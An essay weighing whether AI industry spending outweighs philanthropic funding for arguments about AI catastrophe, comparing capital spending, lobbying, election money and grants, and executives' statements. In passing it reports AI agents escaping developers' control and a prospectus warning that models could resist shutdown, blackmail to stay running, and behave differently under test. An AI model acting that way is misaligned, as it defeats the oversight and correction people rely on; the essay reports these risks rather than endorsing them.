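# Does industry spending on AI reverse the funding imbalance in arguments about AI risk?

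## The claim of a funding imbalance and the reply from industry spending

Critics claim that the debate over AI risk has a funding imbalance. Since about 2014, a handful of philanthropists, most of them with fortunes from technology, have paid researchers, policy staff and writers to work on the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Few people are paid to argue at length that it won't. These critics infer that published writing on the subject makes the danger look greater than it is. Others answer that far more is spent on building AI than on studying its risks, and that the money spent on building it gives people reasons to dismiss the danger.

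The disputed argument, the risk case, is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI systems that match or outdo people at nearly all mental work. Such a system could help design its successors, and progress might then outrun the people overseeing it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give a system that capable the goals its makers intend, or to check that it has them. A system with other goals would have reason to resist correction and gather resources, and humanity could end up extinct or permanently powerless. People who accept the argument differ widely on how likely its conclusion is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*; others who want governments to act give figures of a few per cent.

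A rebuttal here means a sustained written argument that the case for AI risk fails or is much overstated, so a dismissive remark in an interview doesn't count.

### How honest authors can produce a lopsided record

Funding could create an imbalance in published arguments about AI risk even if every author wrote what they believed. Suppose that, of a hundred people who know the subject well, fifty find the risk case persuasive and fifty don't. Donors who fear a catastrophe pay twenty of the persuaded to write full time. Nobody pays the unpersuaded, and two of them write something at weekends. A reader who read all of it would find ten worried authors for every unworried one and conclude that informed opinion leans heavily towards alarm, when it is evenly split.

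Counting authors understates the imbalance, because arguments develop through exchange. A paid author can answer an objection within a week and then answer any reply, while a critic writing in their spare time gives up after one round. Readers then find a long series of objections, each with an unanswered response, which looks just like an argument that has beaten its critics.

Some of the imbalance in arguments about AI risk would exist without any funding. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong motive to write about it, while a person who finds the idea fanciful usually has better things to do, just as few astronomers write books against astrology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a fierce critic of the case for AI risk, found, for example, that Stop AI, a protest group that blockades OpenAI's offices, had four full-time members, about fifteen volunteers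 and none of the usual donors. Philanthropy can therefore account only for the part of the imbalance that exceeds what conviction alone would produce, and nobody has observed how large the imbalance would be without funding.

The claim also matters less to readers who can check each step of the risk case, since they don't need to know who paid for it. Most people can't, so they rely on signs such as how many serious people hold a view and whether the objections were answered, and money can influence both.

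### The accusation in its critics' words

The best-known figure behind the claim comes from Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Using organisations' websites and public lists of donations, she added up grants from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible. The total was half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, now called Coefficient Giving. It covers only work on existential risk and excludes grants on labour markets, privacy, fairness and disinformation. She also traced the funding of the organisations behind the two open letters that brought the risk case into the news in 2023. She reported that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, whose letter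 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of those of the Center for AI Safety, whose letter ranked AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

The total has since grown. In a post that the bookmark page *Test Information Space* preserves, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and that "over $1 Billion" was nearer the truth. Both versions of the total are limited as evidence because the imbalance claim is about essays, while the totals include everything donors gave to the field, including laboratories' technical research.

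Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, against 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. That comparison proves little, since the two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears that the billionaires talk about. He added that a few rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. He is right, but this doesn't answer the narrower complaint that their money changes how many people write on each side.

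Critics with narrower targets have better evidence. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, one critic said of the fellows and staff who work on AI policy in Washington that "the money is overwhelmingly lopsided." Politico found people funded by Open Philanthropy in all three of the Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to look into AI. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a similar arrangement in the press. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and elsewhere and pays their salaries with money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two other funds close to effective altruism. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that a documentary had presented Tristan Harris as a man in the middle, although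 his Center for Humane Technology had taken $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk. These payments are more direct evidence for the claim than total funding is, because they go to people whose job is to inform others.

By the autumn of 2026, the criticism had shifted to motives. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence-software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. In the same weeks, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing the movement of putting shrimp before families. The claim of a funding imbalance does not depend on these accusations and would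 hold even if every donor meant well.

The other half of the claim, that there is a shortage of rebuttals, has drawn much less attention. A reader commented under Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article that he had yet to find a piece on the site that set out the existential risks and answered them step by step, and that he would love to read one.

### The industry reply

Someone who makes the industry reply can grant nearly everything above and still argue that capabilities spending, the money that goes into making AI systems more powerful and selling them, far exceeds anything a foundation gives away. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) puts the stake at $7 trillion. A company that wanted a careful rebuttal could easily afford one.

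The strongest version of the reply is that companies do not need to buy rebuttals, because their money already influences the people whose judgement counts. An engineer whose salary, shares and standing all come from AI has a strong incentive to find the risk case weak. A professor who has never worked for a company may still want its computing power, or jobs there for her students. Such people make up much of the population with the technical knowledge to judge the argument, and they can make the risk case look like a concern of outsiders simply by dismissing it, without writing a rebuttal. On this view, philanthropy pays for scrutiny that nobody with a stake in the product would fund, and the grants correct an existing bias.

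The reply from industry spending works only if industry money exceeds philanthropic money, pushes people towards dismissing the risk, and reaches those who would otherwise write or speak up about it. A huge sum might not affect the argument if it pushes both ways or pays mostly for concrete and chips. In an invented example, industry spends $400 billion in a year and philanthropy spends $100 million. If one industry dollar in ten thousand reaches anybody who might write about the risk, that is $40 million, and philanthropy has more pull on authors.

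The reply must also explain why so few rebuttals have industry money behind them, if the companies have so much money and so much to gain when arguments about AI risk are dismissed. Perhaps ignoring an argument is easier and works as well. Perhaps the money encourages dismissal less than its size suggests, or never reaches the kind of person who writes at length.

### The view that danger sells

According to a rival account, the industry profits from talk of catastrophe, so its money supports the same side as the philanthropists' money instead of offsetting it.

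One version of the argument treats AI companies' warnings of disaster as publicity. National Memo's *The Big Whine* compares the companies to a fertiliser maker that announces its product causes cancer but keeps shipping it. It argues that executives who meant the warnings would shut their companies down, so the warnings must serve some other purpose, such as showing sceptical investors how powerful the product is or making it easier for the government to shield the companies from liability.

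The other version is that companies use fear to win regulation that favours them. Sacks has accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a phrase that appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan and admiring account of him. He argues that an established company can bear the burden of testing and approval before release, but a start-up can't. From the opposite end of politics, Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026) makes much the same charge, that companies invoke unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Sacks holds both that philanthropists paid for the scare and that a company gains from it. These claims are compatible, and if both are true, the written record leans further towards alarm than it would from the donors' influence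 alone, and the industry reply fails at its second link.

Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk seriously, rejects all of these theories, including a third version in which extinction is a distraction from nearer harms. He answers that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the company leaders now sounding the alarm were doing so before they had companies. Those early warnings are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about incentives, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product, and investors may have backed the people whose honest convictions happened to make the product sound formidable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their current staff from discussing existential risk in public, which would be a strange way to run a fear campaign. It would be less strange if a company wanted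 only one approved message, delivered by its leaders.

More than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 asking the White House to slow their companies down, and many of them stand to become rich when the companies go public. Pirate Wires' *meet effective altruisms new kingmakers* (2026) estimates that shares already pledged to philanthropy could then be worth well over $100 billion. The outlet is hostile to effective altruism, the sum depends on share prices that nobody knows yet, and not all of it would go to work on AI. If even a modest part did, industry spending on capabilities would fund the case that AI is risky, though some years later.

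### Four ways that money acts on an argument

"Incentive" is a loose word here, and the disagreement is hard to follow until it is broken up.

A belief effect changes what a person thinks is true. An engineer with shares in an AI company reads one essay saying that the product is dangerous and another saying that it's safe. He looks for mistakes in the first and accepts the second without scrutiny. After a few years of this, he sincerely believes that the case for risk is weak. The same thing can happen to a researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real.

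A selection effect changes who is hired, funded or heard without changing anyone's mind. Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. His departure presumably lowered the team's average worry about AI, though none of his colleagues had changed their minds. Foundations also create a selection effect when they give the one available grant to the applicant who shares their fears.

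In a silence effect, a person keeps a belief but doesn't publish it. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander. Someone with the same opinions who needed the money more might have signed, and the public wouldn't have heard their criticism.

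Opportunity cost is what a person gives up by writing instead of doing better-paid or better-regarded work. A machine-learning researcher might think the risk case rests on a plain mistake, but a proper rebuttal would take her four months. In that time she could finish two technical papers, which her field rewards, or do consulting work for a company. So she writes the papers and complains about the risk case only in conversation.

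These effects call for different remedies. An anonymous questionnaire reveals views that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but it doesn't correct a belief effect, because people with biased beliefs report them truthfully. Selection doesn't change the quality of individual arguments, so a patient reader can still judge each one, provided that somebody wrote down the other side.

The industry reply also tends to leave out opportunity cost. High pay in AI makes it more expensive for anyone with technical skill to spend months on an essay on either side. Philanthropists cover that cost for people who argue that the risk is serious, but nobody regularly covers it for people who write rebuttals. So the same salaries that incline an expert to dismiss the risk may also keep her from writing a rebuttal.

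### What "reverse" could mean

The claim that industry spending reverses the imbalance could mean three things. It could mean that the total incentives to dismiss the risk exceed the total incentives to assert it. It could mean that experts as a group are more dismissive than the evidence warrants, because belief and selection effects from industry outweigh those from philanthropy. Or it could mean that the published record understates the risk, so a reader who relied on it would worry too little.

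Industry money can shift expert opinion towards dismissing AI risk while most of the published arguments still express worry. In the earlier example, a hundred experts split evenly when nobody was paid. Suppose industry money leads ten of the worried experts to dismiss the risk, which leaves forty worried and sixty not. Donors still pay twenty of the forty to write, and two of the sixty still write at weekends. Total incentives and expert opinion now both favour dismissal, but the worried writers outnumber the dismissive ones ten to one. Compared with the original even split, a poll of the experts would understate concern about the risk and the essays would overstate it.

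Strictly, the imbalance claim is only about the written record. Showing that industry has more money doesn't answer it without also showing how that money changes what gets written. But proving that the record is lopsided doesn't show that experts worry too much, and in the example above they worry too little.

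## How much each side spends, and how much of it pays for argument

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run the world's largest data centres, together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on chips and the buildings that house them. They have raised their spending plans since January. Fitzgerald (2026), an analyst who tallies the companies' quarterly reports in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

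| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The total overstates these companies' AI spending, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and many new servers that run ordinary cloud services. It also leaves out the rest of the industry. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the operator of the Colossus AI data centres, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion next year.

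The companies are straining to pay for this. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, and in the same quarter of 2026 they were $45.2 billion short. After the four companies reported their results, investors cut their combined market value by nearly $900 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. A company in this position needs investors to keep believing that AI will earn the money back, so it has a reason to resist the risk case where it leads to rules that slow construction. It has an equally strong reason to resist the claim that AI is overhyped and will disappoint, which is one of the most common grounds for rejecting the risk case. The companies therefore have an incentive to dismiss the risk case in one particular way, by arguing that AI will be enormously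 powerful and will turn out fine.

### Pay and shares

Hardly any of the money spent on chips reaches people who might write essays about AI risk, but employees' pay does. At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of about 4,000, which comes to roughly $6 billion. That average includes sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers, and a few very large awards raise it, so the typical researcher's package could be well above or below it.

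The top packages are roughly 100 times larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a rival trying to hire his staff, and Meta's managers replied that very few people got offers that large. Even a few such offers can change what people across a field think their work is worth.

Most of this pay comes as shares that an employee earns over several years. Their value on paper depends on the company's prospects, and until recently staff at private AI companies had few chances to sell. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic expect their own companies to follow. A listing makes people rich, but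 it can also loosen the tie to the company. An engineer whose savings are all in her employer's shares loses money if the public turns against AI, and once she has sold them and bought an index fund she loses much less. (How shares affect what employees say in public is a matter for their own testimony, later on.)

Someone who earns $1.5 million a year in shares gives up $500,000, not counting salary, by spending four months on a careful essay. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the donors and organisations that work on extreme AI risk, note that nonprofits in general pay below the market rate and offer insecure jobs. So philanthropic salaries don't match industry ones, but they only have to be enough for people who already care about the subject.

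### What philanthropists give in a year

The best-known totals for philanthropy cover many years, so annual figures have to be averaged from them. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, cites a 2023 tally that put Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million. Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars for existential risk work of every kind from 2014 to 2023, an average of $50 million a year.

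Those averages are certainly too low for 2026, because giving grew along with AI. Weiss-Blatt's later total was $883 million, $383 million more than her earlier one. If donors gave the whole increase within two years, that would be about $190 million a year, though some of it may be older grants that she missed the first time. An estimate of $200 million for 2026 seems fair, with a plausible range of $100 million to $300 million. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, because the institute could spend that over decades.

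The working figure also leaves out what governments and companies spend on some of the same research. Müller and Spielkamp mention OpenAI's grants for research on keeping superhuman systems safe, and a British-led programme funded by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. Industry therefore pays for some work that assumes the danger is real.

It is harder to say how much of the $200 million pays for argument. Campos and Schiff describe the field as unusually focused on technical problems, such as working out what happens inside an AI model and getting it to act on human values. Papers on these problems don't argue that AI will kill anyone, although they give the worry some scientific standing, and people on research salaries do write essays in their spare time. The donors' published totals don't separate research from argument. If between a quarter and a half of the money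 goes to writing, policy work and advocacy, a middle estimate is about $65 million (a third of $200 million), within a range from $25 million (a quarter of $100 million) to $150 million (half of $300 million).

### What industry spends on lobbying

Federal lobbying is industry's best-documented spending on persuasion, because American law requires companies to report it. The news site Sludge (2026) put the 2025 total for eleven large technology companies at more than $105 million. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eleven companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. Doubling that gives roughly $84 million for the year, which is less than Sludge's 2025 total, perhaps because the lists of companies differ. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the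 most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Much of that spending is unrelated to AI. Meta is also concerned about social media laws, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) ties the industry's surge in spending partly to court defeats over harm to children. A narrower count includes only companies whose business is AI. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from POGO, a watchdog that investigates the US government, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter and $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of the $37 million was spent in the first nine months of this year, a rate of about $25 million a year.

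Even this narrower count is uncertain by a fifth or more. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the three companies' filings for the same quarter and got $5.79 million: $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. It attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition from tax law while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law.

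The subjects of the lobbying matter as much as the amount spent. Anthropic's filing covers online child safety, export controls on chips and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI's staff talked to officials about cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors share information. Sludge reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 406 lobbyists who named data centres in their filings in 2025, up from 78 in 2023. A lobbyist who argues about electricity bills isn't disputing that AI could cause a catastrophe, and without her, the legislator's staff she talks to would hear the other side from someone else.

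Election spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was far off when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO adds that some companies favour more oversight.

### What both sides spent on the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums and spend them on advertising for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. The AI industry's first large one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the main donors: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of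 2025. One arm of it is a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so outsiders can't calculate the full total.

Public First, a rival network, appeared a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, according to an analysis of election filings (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios (2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. It reserved both gifts for public education and policy work and barred the group from spending them on elections (Anthropic, 2026).

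The two networks' totals after the vote were close. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1.3 million on the pro-regulation side, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in the state, in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

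Leading the Future then lost a second gift of $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it after OpenAI employees objected. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again. Many of those employees hold shares that Brockman's politics were meant to protect, so a large financial stake still left plenty of room for dissent. The objections don't prove that shares have no effect on what people believe about regulation, because some of the staff may have worried more about the company's reputation than about AI risk, and a donation to a super PAC is easy to oppose.

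Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Critics of the industry told him that the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become, and two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. This unpopularity may also help explain why the companies don't pay for rebuttals, because an essay that everyone knew an AI company had paid for would probably persuade few people.

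Election advertising is also strange to count as argument, because an advertisement for a candidate needn't mention AI, let alone catastrophe. Leading the Future spent heavily on candidates in safe seats, many of whom had said little about AI, because a friendly member of Congress can help block a bill.

The companies also pay staff to write about policy, and lobbying reports don't cover most of that work. At Anthropic, at least, some of it supports the risk case. In its policy framework, the company asks that governments have a way to slow or block the release of a dangerous model. The money a company spends on a policy paper therefore doesn't necessarily count as spending for the industry side.

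### Comparing everything each side spends

The companies' planned capital spending, $730 billion at the midpoint, is about 3,650 times the $200 million of philanthropic spending. The ratio falls to 2,400 to 1 with the lowest capital figure and the highest philanthropic one ($720 billion and $300 million), and rises to 7,400 to 1 with the highest capital figure and the lowest philanthropic one ($740 billion and $100 million). Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about philanthropic spending. If a third of the capital spending had nothing to do with AI, the middle ratio would still be above 2,400 to 1.

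People who make the industry reply usually have a ratio like this in mind. It is relevant to what the companies could lose if governments act on the risk case, and to how much of the economy now depends on AI. We can learn very little about authors from it, because most of the money goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies. A pay ratio is a better measure for the people who might write. OpenAI's share awards alone, at roughly $6 billion, are about thirty times the philanthropic total. This matters for belief effects and opportunity cost, since the people who receive such awards have the knowledge to judge the argument and the most to gain from the product.

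### Comparing the money that buys argument

The second calculation leaves out chips, code and pay, and it needs more guesswork. All figures are in millions of dollars for 2026.

| Money for argument | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: federal lobbying | 25 | 65 | 105 | Low is the yearly rate for three AI companies from POGO; high is the 2025 total from Sludge |
| Industry: Leading the Future | 54 | 54 | 125 | Low and middle are the known spending in NDTV Profit; high is everything it raised in late 2025 |
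| **Industry total** | **79** | **119** | **230** | |
| Foundations: writing and advocacy | 25 | 65 | 150 | A quarter to a half of $100–300 million |
| Public First: elections | 63 | 63 | 63 | Its own count |
| Anthropic's gifts for public education | 0 | 20 | 40 | How much Public First Action spends this year is unknown |
| **Total for the risk case or for stricter rules** | **88** | **148** | **253** | |

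If only the foundations count as the other side, industry spends $119 million to their $65 million, or about 1.8 to 1, with extremes of 0.5 to 1 and 9 to 1. If all the money for stricter rules counts, the other side's total is $148 million and the ratio is about 0.8 to 1, with extremes of 0.3 to 1 and 2.6 to 1. So a gap of several thousand to one shrinks to rough parity, and it isn't clear which side spends more.

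Several inputs could change the result. Issue One reports that technology companies and executives had put more than $190 million into super PACs by April, for causes that go beyond AI. Using that figure instead of Leading the Future's $54 million would make the middle industry total $255 million and the ratio 1.7 to 1. Some donors to Public First may also fund the foundations from a different account. 2026 is also an election year. Without the super PACs, foundations and lobbyists each spend about $65 million in the middle case, so spending in an ordinary year looks almost exactly even.

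The ratio shrinks because the two sides buy different things. Spending on data centres depends on customer demand, and a company that doubles its chips has no reason to double its lobbyists. A foundation has few ways to reduce a risk other than research and persuasion, so it spends a large share of its budget on them. In the middle case, industry spends about $1.60 on argument for every $10,000 of its capital spending, while foundations spend about a third of their money on argument.

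The ratio of each side's spending on argument is the relevant one for the imbalance claim, but it overstates industry's contribution to written argument. Lobbying and campaign advertising reach legislators and voters, who don't read long essays about AI, while foundations pay people who write them. The lobbying and super PAC totals include no known payment for a sustained rebuttal. The written record could therefore lean towards alarm even in a year when industry spent twice as much on persuasion. Industry may still affect that record indirectly, through its employees' beliefs and free time.

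### Donors whose fortunes depend on AI

Industry and philanthropy overlap, though both calculations treat them as separate. Moskovitz, the largest donor, made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which plans to spend at least $135 billion this year, mostly on AI, so any Meta shares he still holds are a stake in one of the largest AI builders. He also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main private donors to work on extinction risk, led that round and had invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, runs the company behind Colossus.

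The pattern goes back to the field's beginnings. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then shifted its focus to the dangers in 2005. He later introduced DeepMind's founders to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor and so funded both AI development and warnings about it.

The overlap may soon be much larger. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. If Pirate Wires is right that pledged shares could be worth over $100 billion, giving away 5% a year would distribute $5 billion annually. If a tenth of that went to AI risk, it would come to $500 million a year, two and a half times the working figure for the whole field. Each step in this estimate is a guess,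 but it suggests that a rising share price could do more for the risk case than any foundation has so far.

Suppose a donor holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company and gives grantees 5% of the shares' value each year, or $500 million. If a strict law then halves the share price, the grantees receive $250 million, even though they may have campaigned for that law. An organisation's director could take this into account, without being told to, when deciding whether to call for a halt to all large training runs or for better testing.

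Donors' choice of whom to fund could shape the argument more than grantees' fear of losing a grant. A donor who thinks a careful company should lead AI development will naturally favour applicants who agree, and may see a writer who wants every laboratory closed as unrealistic. The grantees would all be sincere, but readers would see plenty of essays on why AI is dangerous and fewer on whether the donor's company is part of the danger. Musk's support for the Future of Life Institute shows that the effect is hard to predict, since the institute called for a pause in training large models in the same month that he set up an AI company. A cynic would add that the pause would have held back his competitors while he caught up.

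Müller and Spielkamp argue that concern about extinction suits investors. Either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter to anyone, so the worry costs a company nothing now. This argument fits grants for technical research, which a company can welcome and even copy, but not calls to halt training or block releases, since either would cost investors a great deal within months. A donor with AI shares therefore has a financial reason to prefer research to a ban. A grantee who depends on such donors can argue forcefully that AI is dangerous, but has reason to be more careful about saying that its development should stop.

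## What AI companies and their leaders say about catastrophic risk

The heads of AI companies disagree with one another about the dangers of AI, and some have changed their views over time. Yet if building AI gives people a reason to dismiss those dangers, these leaders should dismiss them most firmly, since they have the most money at stake.

| Company and leader | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
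| OpenAI, Sam Altman | February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| | November 2023 | He doesn't think that everyone will go extinct, and expects the best world ever |
| | September 2026 | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | October 2024 | A 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be |
| | September 2025 | A 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" |
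| | September 2026 | Within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | May 2023 | Signed the Center for AI Safety's open letter on extinction |
| xAI, Elon Musk | September 2026 | "Dario is right" |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| | September 2026 | Implies that the industry needs no general slowdown, and mentions that Meta delayed a model over safety |
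| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | June 2023 | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Nvidia, Jensen Huang | November 2023 | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |

The September 2026 entries are all from one exchange. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit such evaluators to OpenAI as well. Zuckerberg's reply, three days after the essay, comes from ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The entries for Hassabis, Nadella and Huang are three years old, so their views may have changed.

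How these leaders came to run AI companies explains who warns of catastrophe better than the amount of money at stake does. Nvidia has probably gained more from AI than any other company, and Huang compared AI to a kitchen appliance, while Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, gives odds of disaster. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis founded laboratories when few investors cared about human-level AI. Most people who did that believed it would be enormously powerful, which makes it easier to believe that it could be enormously dangerous. Nadella, Huang and Zuckerberg already ran large businesses that sold software, chips and advertising, and they added AI when it began to make money. This selection effect put people who accept the risk case at the head of several leading laboratories.

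Until about the end of 2024, the founders' statements suggested that success was changing them. Altman's warnings grew rarer as OpenAI got closer to profit, and the only specific danger he named in a September 2024 essay was job market disruption. Amodei published his optimistic essay a month later, partly to shed his reputation for predicting disaster. An observer could then reasonably have predicted that both men would sound like ordinary technology executives within two years.

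That prediction has been wrong so far, at least for Amodei. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, and his warnings became more specific over the same months. One likely reason is that AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents this year. Public opinion was also turning against AI, which made warnings more popular than they had been in 2024. Altman's change is harder to interpret, because agreeing that the whole industry should slow down doesn't commit his own company to slowing down alone.

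There is some direct evidence that commercial interest lay behind the dismissal of AI risk at Facebook, now Meta. In *Genius Makers*, a history of modern AI, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014, along with some of Facebook's leading researchers, to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

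These leaders also differ in how much they write. The dismissive remarks by Huang and Nadella, and Zuckerberg's from 2016, come from interviews, and none amounts to a rebuttal. Amodei published three essays in 2026 alone: *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June and *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Chief executives in the industry have therefore added more to the written case for AI risk than to the case against it.

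### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus describing its business and the ways investors could lose money. Reuters and the Financial Times saw a draft of Anthropic's in September. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, the draft had 261 pages, of which about 80 covered risks and 48 described the business. The public version followed on 26 October. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages (28%) cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%) for SpaceX.

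Some of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are ordinary, such as losing key staff, but many are not. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to stay running. Another warning is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A flaw in one model could pass into the next, and staff might not notice it. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the September draft, it admitted that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which limits what the company can learn about the model's safety.

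A prospectus is mainly a defence against lawsuits. If a company leaves out a serious risk and investors lose money because of it, they can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. An extra warning adds only a paragraph, so lawyers put in nearly everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks. The mention of existential risk is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's directors think it is.

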